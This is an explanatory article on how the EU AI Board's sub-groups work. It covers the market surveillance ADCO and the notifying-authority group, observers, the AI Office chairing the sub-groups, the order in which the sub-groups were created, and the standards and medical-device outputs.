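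The authorities need to cooperate because companies sell the same AI system in several countries. Suppose the Dutch authority finds that a recruitment program on sale in six countries breaks the rules for high-risk systems. Under Article 79 of the Act, the authority orders the provider to fix the program and informs the Commission and the other states. If the provider does nothing, the authority can take the program off the Dutch market. The other authorities and the Commission then have three months to object. If none does, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must act too. If one objects, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified.

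The sub-group has no formal role in this procedure, but the authorities can use it to compare their tests of the program, or to agree on how to test such programs, before a disagreement reaches the Commission.

### Its role as the AI Act's ADCO

The same sub-group is also the Act's administrative cooperation group, or ADCO. National authorities use ADCOs to coordinate enforcement of EU product laws, such as those on machinery, toys and radio equipment. Article 30 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general law on market surveillance, provides for ADCOs and gives their chairs a place in the Union Product Compliance Network, which links enforcement across product laws. That link is useful for AI because a product such as a talking toy can fall under both the toy rules and the AI Act.

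Article 32 of the same regulation sets out what an ADCO does:

- It promotes uniform application of the law in its field, and communication and trust between the authorities.
- It sets up joint projects, such as cross-border inspection campaigns.
- It develops common methods for market surveillance and spreads good practice.
- It identifies problems that the authorities share and suggests common approaches.
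- It helps to evaluate products, including by comparing risk assessments, test methods and results.

The Commission is supposed to help with market evaluations or studies, mainly to find the parts of the Act that need "specific and urgent coordination" among the authorities (Recital 149, ai-act-law.eu).

The European Artificial Intelligence Board's 2024 rules give the sub-group "independence" when it acts as the ADCO and allow it to adopt recommendations. The other sub-groups can only assist the Board and report to it. The ADCO could therefore recommend a common way of testing recruitment software without the Board's approval, though no authority would have to follow the recommendation. This independence makes sense because the Board's members include ministry officials who have no part in inspections.

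The rules don't specify what majority the ADCO needs to adopt a recommendation at a meeting, but they extend the Board's written procedure to the sub-groups. A recommendation could therefore pass in writing largely because members didn't reply. This is a smaller problem for the ADCO than for the Board, because a testing method that few authorities support will probably go unused.

The Rome meeting took place at the headquarters of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency. The participants came from data protection authorities and from regulators of technology, communications and innovation. They discussed common tools and methods for evaluating AI systems, how to build up their own expertise, and the oversight of advanced AI. In smaller groups, they reviewed each country's progress in applying the Act, and the two Maltese officials presented overviews of those discussions. These subjects fit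 Article 32 well, but the IDPC mentions no joint investigation or recommendation.

This may be because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* describes. Those systems are likely to produce many of the ADCO's cases. Until those rules apply, the authorities can work on the banned uses of AI and on the transparency rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, some member states presented their experience with prohibited practices at the Board's meeting in November 2026.

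### The sub-group for notifying authorities

A certificate from a notified body in one member state is valid in all of them, so if one country's notifying authority approves such bodies too easily, it affects every other country. If one country requires these bodies to employ machine-learning specialists and another accepts general software auditors, companies have a reason to get their certificates in the second.

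The Act has formal remedies for this. Under Article 30, the Commission and the other states can object to a new notified body within two weeks if it has an accreditation certificate, and within two months if it does not. Under Article 37, the Commission can investigate a body whose competence is in doubt. In the sub-group, the authorities can agree on what to look for before they approve a body, which is easier than challenging another country's decision later.

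In March 2025, before the sub-group existed, several Board members asked the Commission for guidance on the rules for notifying authorities and notified bodies, and the AI Office agreed to work on it, according to the Commission's minutes. The Watcher Post reported that the Board was still discussing the governance of conformity assessment in September 2026.

This sub-group covers a narrower field than the ADCO. Providers of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit-scoring software, assess their own compliance. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices.

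The sub-group on notified bodies also has narrower powers than the ADCO. It can examine issues and report to the Board, but the 2024 rules do not give it the ADCO's independence or express right to adopt recommendations. Each state sends one technical-level representative and a substitute from its notifying authority. The rules describe the sub-group's subject as "notified authorities", which do not exist; the Act's term is "notified bodies".

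### Who may attend

Article 9 of the 2024 rules admits the European Data Protection Supervisor, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway to all the sub-groups as observers. However, the AI Office reminded the member states in its July 2025 letter that ADCO meetings are only for market surveillance authorities and the Commission, under Article 30 of Regulation 2019/1020. On that reading, the observers would have to stay out of the sub-group whenever it acts as the ADCO.

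The EDPS could attend as the market surveillance authority for the EU's institutions, which reduces the conflict in its case. The three countries have a weaker claim until they apply the AI Act through the European Economic Area and have their own authorities to enforce it. Article 30 is also less strict than the letter suggests, because it lets an ADCO invite industry, consumer groups, testing laboratories and others when they are relevant to the subject.

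If the authorities want to discuss an ongoing case in private, they can ask the sub-group's chair to exclude the observers, just as members of the Board can ask the Board's chair. The sub-group could admit the observers to general discussions and close the meeting for its work as the ADCO. The IDPC mentions neither the EDPS nor the three countries in its account of the Rome meeting, but it does not list all the participants.

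The Act also allows representatives of the Advisory Forum to attend sub-groups as observers where appropriate. This provision follows the sentence on other sub-groups and refers to "such sub-groups", so it probably does not cover the two standing ones. The European Forum for Innovation Facilitators is the observer in the sub-group on regulatory sandboxes. It connects national financial supervisors that run sandboxes or advise companies on new technology, so it has practical experience of the schemes that the AI Act requires.

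### Who chairs the sub-groups

Under the 2024 rules, the AI Office chairs every sub-group, and the members may elect a co-chair from among themselves. The AI Office also provides the secretariat and, after consulting the Board's chair, proposes the terms of reference for the Board to adopt. It therefore has a stronger position in the sub-groups than on the Board, which it cannot chair.

This is unusual, because the chair of an ADCO normally comes from one of the national authorities. Regulation 2019/1020 lists the ADCO chairs and the Commission's representatives separately among the members of the Union Product Compliance Network, which suggests that its drafters did not expect Commission officials to do both jobs.

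There are practical reasons for the AI Act's arrangement. In March 2025, Board members complained about a lack of resources and the difficulty of finding technical experts, and many of the national authorities were new or did not yet exist. The AI Office already had staff working on the Act. But it is also an enforcer, with new powers under the Digital Omnibus, and its interests may differ from those of the national authorities, for instance over who should handle a case. It is hard to see how the ADCO can be fully independent if the AI Office runs its meetings and is responsible for its reports to the Board.

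In practice, the AI Office may already share the job of chairing the ADCO. Marco Capotondi of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency chaired the ADCO's Rome meeting, according to the IDPC. He may be the sub-group's elected co-chair, or he may have presided only because his agency hosted the meeting.

### The order of creation

The Board planned its sub-groups at its first meeting, in September 2024, and set them up in three phases. Slides from the European Commission list the six in the first phase: the innovation ecosystem, prohibited practices, standards, regulatory sandboxes, general-purpose AI, and the overlap with the law on medical devices. The Board adopted terms of reference for its first sub-groups in December 2024 and for the second-phase sub-groups in March 2025. By then all the sub-groups in both phases were meeting regularly.

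The two standing sub-groups that the Act requires came last because member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would sit on them. The topic sub-groups could start earlier because a state could send any official with the right expertise, including its representative on the Board.

The AI Office requested nominations five days before that deadline and gave the states until 15 September to reply. It advised states that had not finished naming their authorities to nominate someone provisionally from the bodies they expected to choose. Without this option, the sub-groups would have started with members missing or waited for the slowest governments. But some early members may have come from bodies that did not yet have powers under the Act.

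The AI Office planned the first meetings for early autumn 2025, but the European Commission's page on the Board gives no dates for them. It also lists no terms of reference, co-chairs, work plans or documents from either standing sub-group. The AI Office has to publish agendas and minutes for the Board but not for the sub-groups, which only have to appear in the register of expert groups. Some secrecy is reasonable when authorities discuss investigations, but it is harder to justify for terms of reference or a work plan.

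### The topic sub-groups

The table covers the main topic sub-groups. The sub-groups on other product laws, Annex III, law enforcement and financial services were not among the first six and presumably belong to the second phase. The last column lists only documents on the Commission's page, so a sub-group with no document listed may still have advised the Board or the Commission in private.

| Sub-group | Start | Published documents |
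|---|---|---|
| Innovation ecosystem | Late 2024 | None listed |
| Prohibited practices | Late 2024 | None listed |
| Standards | Late 2024 | Three reports |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Late 2024 | None listed |
| General-purpose AI | Late 2024 | None listed |
| Medical devices | Late 2024 | Questions and answers, with the Medical Device Coordination Group |
| Interplay with other EU product laws | By March 2025 | None listed |
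| High-risk uses in Annex III | By March 2025 | None listed |
| Law enforcement | By March 2025 | None listed |
| Financial services | By March 2025 | None listed |
| Transparency | October 2025 | None listed |

The Board created the transparency sub-group outside the three phases, when the Commission began work on guidelines and a code of practice for Article 50 of the Act. That article covers duties such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot and labelling deepfakes. In *Member States’ nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency*, Sioli (2025) asked for experts from national ministries, although market surveillance authorities would later enforce the rules. The letter was signed on 3 October, with nominations due on 15 October and the first meeting set for 23 October.

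Temporary sub-groups must dissolve once they have done their work. The sub-group on prohibited practices might have finished after the Commission issued its guidelines on them in February 2025, but the Digital Omnibus has since added two prohibitions.

The sub-group on standards has published the most. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows them, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover, so delays in writing them make compliance harder. In March 2025 several Board members stressed how much the Act depended on these standards.

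One of the sub-group's three reports explains to the public how the standards work. Another covers work at international bodies such as ISO and the International Telecommunication Union. The third is about where more or clearer standards will be needed over the following 12 months. For this third report, the sub-group surveyed the member states, and each delegation sent one combined answer after consulting its authorities, standards experts, industry, researchers and, in some cases, civil society. The resulting report is more useful to the Commission than 27 separate lists of requests, although a combined national answer can hide disagreement, for example between a country's companies and its regulators. The three reports are probably the ones the Board endorsed in March 2026, which the European Commission said would appear shortly.

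### The answers on medical devices

The June 2025 document on medical devices shows what a topic sub-group can do well. Makers of medical AI have to follow both the AI Act and the EU's regulations on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood). The Board's sub-group wrote the document's answers with the Medical Device Coordination Group, where national medical device authorities work together. The 2024 rules allow joint meetings and documents with other expert groups.

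A central question is when the AI in a medical device counts as high-risk. As the Act stood in June 2025, it did if it was itself a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device needed an assessment by a notified body. Software that helps doctors diagnose disease from scans normally meets both conditions, but software in the lowest risk class does not, because manufacturers can generally put it on the market without a notified body. According to the answers, high-risk status under the AI Act does not move a device into a higher class under the medical rules, and a manufacturer can keep one set of technical documentation for both laws.

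The answers are not binding, and a court could read either law differently. They still help manufacturers, who are less likely to get contradictory instructions because the authorities responsible for both laws agreed on the answers. The Commission describes them as a first set and plans to update them regularly. They predate the Digital Omnibus, so they may not reflect the amended Act.

### The sub-groups under the 2026 rules

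The Commission's announcement of the 2026 rules mentions no change to the sub-groups. A change is possible, since Austria's 2025 reform proposal covered the Board's relations with its working groups. The new rules cannot abolish the two standing sub-groups or move the ADCO role elsewhere, because the Act requires both. The AI Office's right to chair the sub-groups comes only from the 2024 rules, so the Board was free to give that job to national officials.
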